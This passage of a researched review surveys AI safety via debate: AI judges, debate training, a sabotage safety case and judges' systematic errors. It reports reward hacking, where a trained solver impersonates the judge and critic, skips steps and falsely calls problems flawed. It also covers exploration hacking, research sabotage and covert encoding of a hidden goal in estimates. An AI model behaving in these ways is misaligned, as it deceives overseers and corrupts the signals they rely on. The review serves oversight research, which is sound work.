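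Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge debate's central assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when they controlled for confidence in three-judge panels and corrected for the number of tests, the difference between minorities that were right and those that were wrong was not significant (p = .22). The judges also had not been trained as debaters to expose each other's errors. The result is better evidence that copies of one model defer to a majority, whether or not the majority is right.

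Mixed panels, which combined several models with different demographic personas, showed the opposite pattern. In groups of seven, minorities with the correct answer gave way 11.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for minorities with a wrong answer, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the personas.

Increasing panels from three judges to seven did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant margin. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that judge whether answers are correct, found a similar result. Its best three-model jury scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, because the top models mostly made the same mistakes.

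## AI judges and debaters trained to win

Human verdicts are slow to collect. Khan and colleagues took weeks to gather 953, while Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models for a single study in the same year. Most researchers therefore replace the human judge with an AI model weaker than the debaters. They hope a weak model judging a strong one will behave like a person judging a system more capable than any human.

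Some developers expect AI models to judge debates permanently. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that an AI agent can produce millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) on one task, far more than a person could check quickly. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. If they are right, experiments with AI judges test the setup developers will actually use.

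Experiments that use an AI judge only as a substitute for a person assume that weak models make similar mistakes to people and that debate corrects them in a similar way. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions. The people in the study by Carro and colleagues improved after debates, while most of the AI judges did not. Judges and debaters often come from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots. Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5, a rival company's model, lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest. They also suspect that developers train models mainly to answer questions and rarely to judge debates, so a poor result may partly reflect the judge's lack of training for the task.

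### Revealing pixels to a weak classifier

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment with an AI judge in their 2018 proposal, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw a digit hidden from the judge. One named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing single inked pixels until the judge had seen six. The judge was a small neural network already trained to recognise digits from six randomly chosen inked pixels, and its accuracy at that task was 59.4%. When the players picked the pixels and the judge chose between their two digits, it was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

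Part of this increase may come from the change of task, because the unaided judge chose among ten digits and the debate judge between two. A second version of the game, which allows a closer comparison, let the judge choose any of the ten digits. The liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. Accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so debate still added 15 and 11.5 points. The liar did much better in this version because the lie could change during the game, which supports the rule that debaters must state an answer at the start and stick to it.

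The players in this experiment chose each move with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations against the judge, rather than learning how to play. The experiment therefore approximates perfect play by two players who can consult the judge as often as they like, which makes it closer to the theorems about debate than to training. Most of the lies that worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For instance, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The honest player could have refuted this by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules allowed players to show only inked pixels. Even with near-perfect play, the honest side can lose if the rules prevent it from showing the judge the decisive evidence.

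### When the judge can see everything

The MNIST judge lacked information, as did the judges in later experiments who could not read the story. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps a judge who has all the information but less ability. They used nine tasks, each with 128 two-answer questions. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the sixth included images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

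Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task, but it compared less favourably with direct answering. The table shows how each judge did with debate and when answering alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Text questions, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
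| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate made no significant difference on the questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. On questions about a hidden article, every judge did best when allowed to read it. So debate was a fairly good way to pass on information that the judge lacked, but it helped little or not at all when the judge and debaters had the same information.

Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with open consultancy, a harder baseline to beat because the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. Debate had no overall advantage. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy on the hidden-article tasks, and on the other tasks the judge that did best with debates was about equally accurate with both.

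The two methods led to different mistakes, however. Judges mostly agreed with an open consultant, whether it was right or wrong. A judge who always agreed would score 88% on the hidden-article questions while approving all of the consultant's errors. When an opponent argued against a debater's chosen answer, judges caught errors much more often but also rejected more right answers. These effects may cancel out for someone who just wants an answer, but they may not in training, because a judge who approves a model's errors teaches the model to repeat them.

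### How far apart judge and debaters can be

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the result depends on the difference in ability. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. A 400-point lead in these ratings corresponds to winning about ten contests in eleven. They then gave each model separate ratings as a judge and as a debater.

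On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at leading judges to the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues find this promising, since a model that specialises in oversight might still judge well when debaters are very persuasive. The result is also a little disappointing, because stronger debaters should make the judge more accurate if debate works as its inventors hoped. Khan and colleagues did find that effect, and the nine-task study found it to a smaller degree.

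Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points, allowing for a chain of intermediate models that each oversee a slightly stronger one. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games: a party game about finding a hidden killer, a search for malicious changes in computer code, and a simulated escape by an AI system. The debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so their figures are not directly comparable with debate's. All the estimates fall as the gap widens, and the one for debate approaches 50%. They are extrapolations from fitted lines, and nobody ran the chains of overseers.

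General ability may be the wrong thing to measure, though. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model (the proposer) solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of it (the critic) said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model, which saw the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither debater had to defend a position it had not chosen. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

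The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how the judges' scores changed when the researchers added a critic.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
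| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is without the critic's help. In the two pairs where debate failed, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge must check what the critic says. In the three successful pairs, judges who reached the right verdict had nearly always worked through the solution themselves. The gpt-oss judge worked through the solution in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

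This result complicates the common argument that oversight is possible because checking an answer is easier than producing one. Every debater model in the study was better at checking solutions than at finding them, including those in the pairs where debate made no difference. The benefit of debate depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge could.

The condition is still a hypothesis because there are only five pairs. Both parts failed in the same two pairs, so the data can't show whether either failure alone would be enough to make debate fail. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post that the same researchers rewrote in June 2026 to include a mathematics task, instead says that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. If only that threshold matters, making the judge more capable is always safe, whereas if the critic's lead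 is what matters, a judge that catches up with the critic will stop benefiting. The critic's lead better explains the results for Gemini Pro 1.5, which did worse judging debates between its own copies than answering alone.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. A developer would want this improvement before using the verdicts for training, but Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on them.

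### Turning verdicts into rewards

To train a debater, developers must convert each verdict into a number. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both Alice, who writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and Bob, who writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and says whether Alice's final answer is right. Because the judge's answers vary, the researchers ask it eight times. If it sides with Alice six times, she receives 6/8 = 0.75 and Bob receives the remaining 0.25. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward responses more likely, so the model learns both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge stays the same throughout, and the training uses no answer key.

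*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a different method, based on pairs of speeches. At each turn, the model writes two speeches for the same side. The researchers let the debate continue from each and record the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. If these averages are r₁ and r₂, training pushes the model towards preferring the first speech with probability

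p = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

If the first speech leaves the judge 80% confident and the second 60%, p is about 80%. If both speeches leave the judge equally confident, p is 50% and training favours neither. The judge's confidence carries more information than a win or loss alone, and models trained on it beat models trained only on wins and losses in head-to-head debates.

### Self-play on hidden stories

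Michael's group used this second method to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model for its time, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had first trained on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and Khan, as proposed in 2018. This training made the judge's confidence more realistic and made it less likely to agree with whoever was speaking.

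Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge was also four percentage points more accurate in debates between two copies of the trained model than in debates between two copies of the untrained one. An earlier attempt by another researcher to train debaters had not produced a significant increase in judge accuracy. When Michael's group trained a model as a lone consultant, the model also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

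After training, the debater also quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeats from its first. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well when GPT-4o judged (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so they seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge.

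The opponent's replies contributed little, however. The researchers compared four ways of presenting the arguments and averaged the results over all stages of training.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with a debate than with a lone consultant. Seven of those points come from hearing a case for each answer, even though neither consultant saw what the other had written. The other two may come from better training rather than from rebuttals, since judges were equally accurate when debaters had no chance to reply. The original theory was that debate works because debaters can refute lies, so this experiment supports training against an opponent more than it supports that theory.

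The experiment could not show whether debate makes a model more truthful, because the researchers assigned the answers.

### Reward hacking

A model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. This is a particular danger in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge replaces the human raters, because the model can produce a huge number of answers for a judge whose weaknesses never change. The typical sign is that rewards keep rising while the quality of the work falls.

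In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents this. They chose competition mathematics because every final answer could be checked, but in debate training they used the right answers only to measure progress. The debater was a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary AI feedback, in which the judge reads Alice's solution and there is no Bob. They also trained it directly on the right answers, as an approximate upper limit.

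| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI feedback, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between AI feedback and the right answers, or about 45%. With ordinary AI feedback, accuracy began to fall soon after its peak while the judge's approval continued to rise. Accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. On tasks without known answers, developers could not see accuracy peak and would not know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than the 2.1-point gain suggests.

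Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments into solutions that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Alice also skipped steps, used an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the impersonations did not become common.

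The researchers then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, which made reward hacking come faster. Bob's critique slowed it, and letting Alice reply slowed it further. With her reply, Alice's accuracy nearly matched what debate had achieved with the stronger judge. The researchers also tried asking the judge which of two solutions was better, and making Alice set out her solution in short numbered steps, but each remedy did worse than ordinary AI feedback.

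Kenton and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with AI feedback from a fixed judge. It comes from only four runs with debate and three without, which differed in their settings as well as by chance. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter to keep debate stable, and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. Slower learning could have delayed reward hacking even without Bob, although it is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

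Another team trained debaters on easier mathematics questions at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, that team's debater, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, could already solve most of the problems, so the team limited how long it could reason before answering. Training with a weaker judge made its solutions more accurate, but the judge's verdicts became less reliable over time. Debate improved the model's answers in both experiments, but its effect on the judge's reliability differed. It's hard to say why, because the experiments used different models, problems and rules. Trained debaters can also learn to exploit the judge, and Kenton and colleagues obtained their result only after limiting Bob's critiques to 50 to 150 words.

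Bob's behaviour would matter less in a finished product, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case available whatever the facts. On this view, Bob may lie as long as his attacks force Alice to write solutions that are correct and easy to check. A critic that finds real errors would still be better, but it was hard to train one. In a separate test, the researchers used the right answers to calculate Bob's rewards. He learned to classify Alice's solutions well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

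The experiment covers only one kind of task, in which every answer is right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect that on subjective questions, an AI judge would find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

### What prompting cannot show about training

Most experiments with AI judges, and all those described so far with human judges and AI debaters, instructed existing models to debate, so they show how models argue before being rewarded for winning. The theorems about debate apply after training has finished, when neither side can improve.

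Debaters' behaviour can change a great deal during training. In one version of their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob to put the truth before winning and to confirm any correct solution. He often confirmed correct solutions early in training, but rarely did by the end. In another version, they told him to attack the solution as strongly as he could, and he ended up behaving the same way. When they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, she obeyed at first, but learned to ignore the instructions because correct answers were easier to defend. In both cases the rewards mattered more than the instructions, so a prompted debate between apparently honest models is weak evidence of how they would behave after training.

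Negative results from prompting are just as hard to interpret. Extra rounds made no significant difference in the 2024 study of nine tasks, and Elasky and colleagues found that removing all rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairs where debate helped. But an extra round did help when Kenton and colleagues trained debaters with a weakened judge, so models may need training to use replies well.

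The research group Arcadia Alignment has tried a compromise that takes fewer resources than training. For each question, its researchers had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then simulated a more skilled proposer by favouring the solutions that scored best with the judge, and a more skilled critic by favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's score. On programming problems, selecting solutions without any critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, as in reward hacking. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. But selecting the strongest critiques gave no significant improvement over ordinary critiques, on programming or on the two other tasks.

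That would be useful to know, since a fixed critic is much simpler than one that trains alongside the proposer. However, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training against a fixed critic was no better than ordinary AI feedback, and concluded that Bob had to learn too. Arcadia's study covered only 28 questions in its main analysis, and the researchers say it could have missed small effects. Its method also treats each question separately, so it cannot reproduce what happens when a model learns a trick on one question and uses it on all the others.

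Such tricks may carry over to new problems more easily than real skill. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, what the model had learned about convincing the judge generalized better than the mathematics it had learned. They suggest this is probably because the judge makes much the same mistakes on every problem, while solving each problem takes more specific knowledge.

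## What a safety argument from debate requires of the judge

An experiment can show that debate improves a model's answers or a judge's verdicts. A company deciding whether to use a powerful AI system also needs what engineers call a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system will not cause a disaster when used as the company plans to use it. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one in 2025 for a system trained by debate. They concede that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", and several of its premises depend on research that nobody has done yet.

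### The argument

The imagined system is an AI agent, slightly more capable than people, that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send it a question that doesn't involve value judgements. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The sketch focuses on sabotage, in which the agent fakes data, runs misleading experiments or hides false claims in the paper.

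The argument that this won't happen has six premises.

1. **Good human input.** People, and the model that imitates them, judge the small claims at the end of each debate reliably enough.
2. **A game that rewards honesty.** When both debaters play their best strategies, their answers are correct in all but a small share of cases.
3. **Training that finds those strategies.**
4. **Enough exploration.** The debaters do not avoid trying arguments that would have earned a high reward.
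5. **Continued training.** Debates go on while the system is in use, and developers keep retraining it on the verdicts.
6. **Low stakes.** The few errors that remain cannot add up to a disaster.

The argument needs the exploration premise because training can only reinforce what a model tries. If neither debater ever mentions a certain kind of flaw, neither is rewarded for doing so, and the flaw stays hidden however long training lasts. When a model avoids trying something on purpose, researchers call it exploration hacking. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the two had not been leaving good arguments unused. Buhl and colleagues like this approach because developers would only have to show that the model was not passing up rewards, without having to define or detect "scheming".

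Continued training, also called online training, addresses the problem of a model that behaves well in training and differently afterwards. Debaters argue about the agent's actions as it works, and developers retrain it at regular intervals. Developers also put the finished paper through several debates and use it only if it passes all of them. In an online summary, Buhl and colleagues say that the first four premises would solve outer alignment (rewarding the behaviour developers want). Continued training would then solve inner alignment (getting a model to pursue the intended goal in new situations), but only well enough for low-stakes settings.

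### What "low-stakes" means

Paul Christiano defines a setting as low-stakes if D × k is small compared with everything at stake, where D is the most damage a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers retrain it. If one bad decision can cost at most £1,000 and developers retrain the system every 50 decisions, it can do at most £50,000 of damage between retrainings, which a project worth £100 million can absorb. The setting is not low-stakes if a single decision could let the system escape from the datacentre, because retraining it afterwards would be no use.

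With a perfect reward signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than D × k × √T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. If training leaves an error rate of ε, the bound gains another term, D × ε × T, whose contribution to the average does not shrink. In the example above, leaving out constant factors, the cost of learning falls to £5 per decision after 100 million decisions, but an error rate of 1% still costs up to £10 per decision.

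How errors are spread across runs matters too. Suppose that sabotaging a paper takes 20 bad actions in a run of 1,000, and the agent's error rate is 1%. If the errors are independent, a run contains ten on average, and only about 0.3% of runs contain 20 or more. But the error rate is also 1% if 99 runs are flawless and every action in one other run is bad. Continued training can interrupt a burst of bad actions only if the judge recognises them as bad.

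To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is the worst the system could make. They accept that the most dangerous future systems will probably not be used in low-stakes settings. They hope earlier systems, used carefully, could help with the research needed to make later ones safe.

### Which premises have support

| Premise | Support so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Good human input | Some experiments in which debate made judges more accurate | Nobody knows how large judges' systematic errors are |
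| A game that rewards honesty | A proof, for arguments that survive small errors | Debaters can still shift the meaning of a term between claims |
| Training that finds the best strategies | Some successful training on mathematics | No evidence that training gets close to an equilibrium |
| Enough exploration | Ideas for tests | No working method |
| Continued training | Follows from the set-up if developers configure it properly | Only as good as the verdicts |
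| Low stakes | An isolated datacentre with regular resets | Nobody has shown how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The sketch called the proof "forthcoming", and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published it for prover-estimator debate. The successful training includes the experiment in which Kenton and colleagues found that an opponent reduced reward hacking.

Of the argument's six premises, the one about the judge is especially important, because two of the others make things worse if the judge is wrong. If the judge rewards a particular falsehood, a model that explores thoroughly will find it sooner, and continued training will keep reinforcing it.

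### What the judge must be able to do

"Good human input" requires a disputed claim to break down into parts that the judge can understand and check in the time available. The judge also has to care more about the truth than about finishing early or reaching a favoured conclusion, which is easier to expect of a safety researcher than of the general public.

The honest debater must also be able to defend the truth against a simpler falsehood. Suppose that accepted physics is wrong in some respect and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can argue from what the judge learned at school. The honest one can start by pointing to observations that the accepted theory cannot explain, without first teaching a whole new theory. But the judge has to keep reading long enough to see the accepted theory fail.

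A claim with several necessary parts falls if the opponent defeats any one of them. This is fair to an honest debater if the judge rules correctly on the part under attack. The opponent has to choose one part and cannot go back for another, so if every part is true, the honest debater should win whichever the opponent picks. But an opponent who can predict which part the judge will get wrong will choose that one.

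### Random and systematic errors

Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors by the judge, because they expect random ones to average out during training. A careless judge and a judge with a blind spot might each give the wrong verdict in 100 of 1,000 debates, but only the second judge's errors would be systematic.

The careless judge has a 10% chance of making a mistake on any question. With the usual +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an honest debater averages 0.8 per debate and a dishonest one averages −0.8. Training still favours honesty on every question, though it may need more debates. Neural networks can tolerate far more noise than this. They can learn to read handwritten digits even when the training data contains twenty random labels for every correct one.

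The other judge is always right, except on the 100 of the 1,000 questions that involve a graph. On those the judge is always wrong, so a lie always earns +1 and the truth −1, and more debates reinforce lying. If debaters can work a graph into any argument, they can also spread the error to the other 900 questions, and the 10% error rate measured before training will be a poor guide to the rate afterwards. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) therefore proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer.

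Repeating the check doesn't solve this problem. A false paper with a one-in-ten chance of surviving each debate will survive five debates once in 100,000 attempts if the chances are independent, but a paper that survives because it falls in the judges' blind spot will survive all five every time.

Debate guards against a judge's blind spots by letting the opponent point them out, for example by explaining why a graph is misleading. The dangerous errors are therefore the ones judges keep making after the opponent has pointed them out.

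### Persuasion with an opponent

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A system this persuasive would be a dangerous consultant, but in a debate it would face an equally persuasive opponent. If persuasive skill works equally well for both sides, it should largely cancel out, so the outcome would depend mostly on the facts. It would not cancel out if it works better for lies. The paper's results don't show which is the case.

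In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether presentation tricks work when an opponent can reply. Two AI debaters argued about a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The 369 judges had not read the story, and each judged one debate. In most debates, one side used one of four tricks: fixing the judge's attention on early information, faulty logic, needless jargon or extra length. The honest side used them as often as the dishonest side.

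The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win 58.6%, for an average reward of 0.17. If the honest side's natural advantage were smaller than 8.6 points, a dishonest debater could cancel it with tricks like these.

This is good evidence that an opponent does not neutralise such tricks, but the size of the effect is less certain. None of the four was statistically significant on its own, and the longer speeches included an extra reason that may have deserved some weight. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, which makes the tricks stronger than average, although training would select for strong tricks much more heavily. The study didn't test debates in which both sides used tricks, which training would probably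 produce.

Judges who correctly named the side using a trick were less likely to have voted for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing manipulation may protect people from it. But the researchers asked judges about bias only after the verdict, and judges may have been more inclined to see bias in the side they had rejected. Judges were also right more often when the honest side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). The honest side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the difference may be due to the stories rather than the speaking order.

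### Errors in the sketch's own field

Buhl and colleagues limited their sketch to AI research partly because they expected moral and emotional biases to matter less there. Three of the four researchers have since become more pessimistic about that field. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that many alignment research tasks have no clear criteria for success and that human judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed. AI agents could therefore produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" without intending sabotage. People who hope that a new safety method works may also be too ready to believe evidence that it does.

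According to the online version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, debate may not solve this because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten experiments that rely on the same faulty test amount to one piece of evidence. A judge who sees only one experiment at the end of each debate could approve all ten without noticing that they rely on the same test.

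Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would otherwise have happened, and lack of expertise. They argue that researchers have barely examined the human judgements on which alignment training depends. Some of the existing evidence may also overstate how well human oversight works. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed earlier work on simple oversight methods and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

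### When nobody knows where the errors are

Developers can avoid errors they know about, for instance by letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers the harder case in which nobody knows where the errors are. He assumes only that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of some range of questions. One debater, Alice, argues for a claim, and the other, Bob, argues against it. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If Alice still wins, her conclusion does not depend on any small set of answers that might be mistaken.

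In the earlier example, Alice claims that most of 99 papers support an assumption, and 66 of them do. If the range consists of one question about each paper and ε is 10%, Bob can overwrite nine answers. That leaves 57 papers in support, so Alice still wins. If only 55 papers support the assumption, Bob can reduce the number to 46, and Alice loses even though she is right. For debaters with unlimited computing power, Irving says that Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives this kind of overwriting.

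Bob needs to specify which answers he will overwrite, but a full list would be far too long. Irving's solution is to use a frozen copy of Bob that classifies any given question as rejected or not. The judge tests the copy on random questions to check that it stays within the limit.

Choosing the range of questions on which judges must be accurate is a serious difficulty. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate towards the other 1%. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume people answer those questions well.

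In a comment on the post, the cryptographer Wei Dai raised a related problem. If the range contains a million questions instead of 99, an ε of 10% lets Bob overwrite 100,000 answers, including every one that matters to Alice's claim. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. The reply in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* was that bigger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. That would give the largest safety margin that still allows useful progress, but it might not cover the errors people actually make.

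### Juries in theory

A jury could help if its members have different blind spots. Carro and colleagues report that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

Suppose three judges each fall for 10 out of 100 misleading arguments. If no argument fools more than one judge, the majority is right about all 100. But if the same 10 arguments fool all three, the majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge, and debaters trained to win will use those 10.

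Between these extremes, the benefit shrinks quickly as judges' errors become more correlated. According to a formula in *SLMJury*, if r is the correlation between their errors, the vote of K judges is about as steady as that of K / (1 + (K − 1) × r) independent judges. Seven judges are equivalent to about 3.2 independent ones when r = 0.2, and to about 1.3 when r = 0.7. At r = 0.7, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.4. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for juries that used a single MiniMax model, and 0.94 to 0.97 for juries that used a single Qwen3 model. In the experiments with AI panels described earlier, discussion likewise helped mixed panels but not panels of copies.

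An average correlation can still make a jury look safer than it is. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claims debaters can find, and that jurors who disagree healthily on most questions may share a blind spot. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, in which debaters defended assigned statements, tested only the average case. It is also unclear how juries should weigh their members' votes. The research priorities of UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, include weighting judges' answers by their confidence, but judges tend to be confident about their blind spots because they would check them if they had doubts.

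### Misleading with true statements

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers debates in which the verdict is right and every statement is accurate, but the debater still has an agenda. In the paper's example, a debater correctly proves that a bridge is unsafe. Several sets of evidence would prove this, and the debater picks the one that also suggests that the owners neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about.

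They model this as a debater with two goals. It must win about as often as an honest debater would, and among the strategies that achieve this, it picks the one that best serves its hidden goal. They apply the model to doubly-efficient debate, where Alice estimates a probability at each step and Bob may challenge any estimate that is too far off. To pass on a hidden fact with two possible values, Alice raises every estimate by a small amount, Δ, if the fact has one value and lowers every estimate by Δ if it has the other.

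If Δ is small enough, Bob has no grounds to object, and Alice wins about as often as if she had been honest. Under the strictest version of the protocol's condition on how far errors can spread, Δ can be almost 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points. Alice could say that 75.04% of people would call a study flawed when the true figure is 75%. One such shift reveals almost nothing about the hidden fact, but the total information is proportional to Δ² times the number of steps. With Δ near 1/2,400, the transcript reveals much of the hidden fact after a few million steps.

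Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps as well as single estimates. Honest errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out, while a dishonest Alice's errors always lean the same way. An honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, but one whose lean exceeds a certain limit wins less than 1% of the time. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of W. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch the largest lean that Bob could not have challenged using single estimates alone. Catching one a tenth as large takes 25,600 steps and more work for the judge.

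The theorem measures how much information a transcript carries, and the researchers mention distorted beliefs only as a possible extension. A shift of 0.04 percentage points is too small for a person to notice or be misled by. People are more likely to be misled by which facts a debater chooses and their order, as with the bridge. The safeguard does not cover that, because each of the debater's facts about maintenance could be exactly right.

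## Whether debate can settle questions of value

In the hidden-story experiments, researchers could check every verdict against the text. Nobody can check an answer that way when the question is, for example, whether an employer may read its staff's private messages to stop a leak. Researchers can't assess whether debate answers such questions well until they say what would make an answer correct.

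### What a moral verdict reports

Suppose a judge, Carol, starts out thinking that the employer may read the messages, and a debate changes her mind. If she spent another month on the question, talking to managers and to people whose messages had been read, she would return to her original view. Which debater was honest depends on what her verdict is supposed to represent.

An answer to a question of value might report a moral fact. In that case, the honest debater is the one whose answer is true, whatever Carol thinks now or later, and "the honest side wins" means that judges tend to reach the moral truth. Nobody can check directly whether they do, and if Carol shares the prejudices of her time, her mistakes may go unnoticed.

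The verdict might instead describe Carol's current opinion. If that means her opinion before the debate, then the debate led her to the wrong verdict, and asking her would have been quicker. If it means her opinion afterwards, then whoever persuaded her was honest by definition. Debate's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, is then empty because no lie could succeed.

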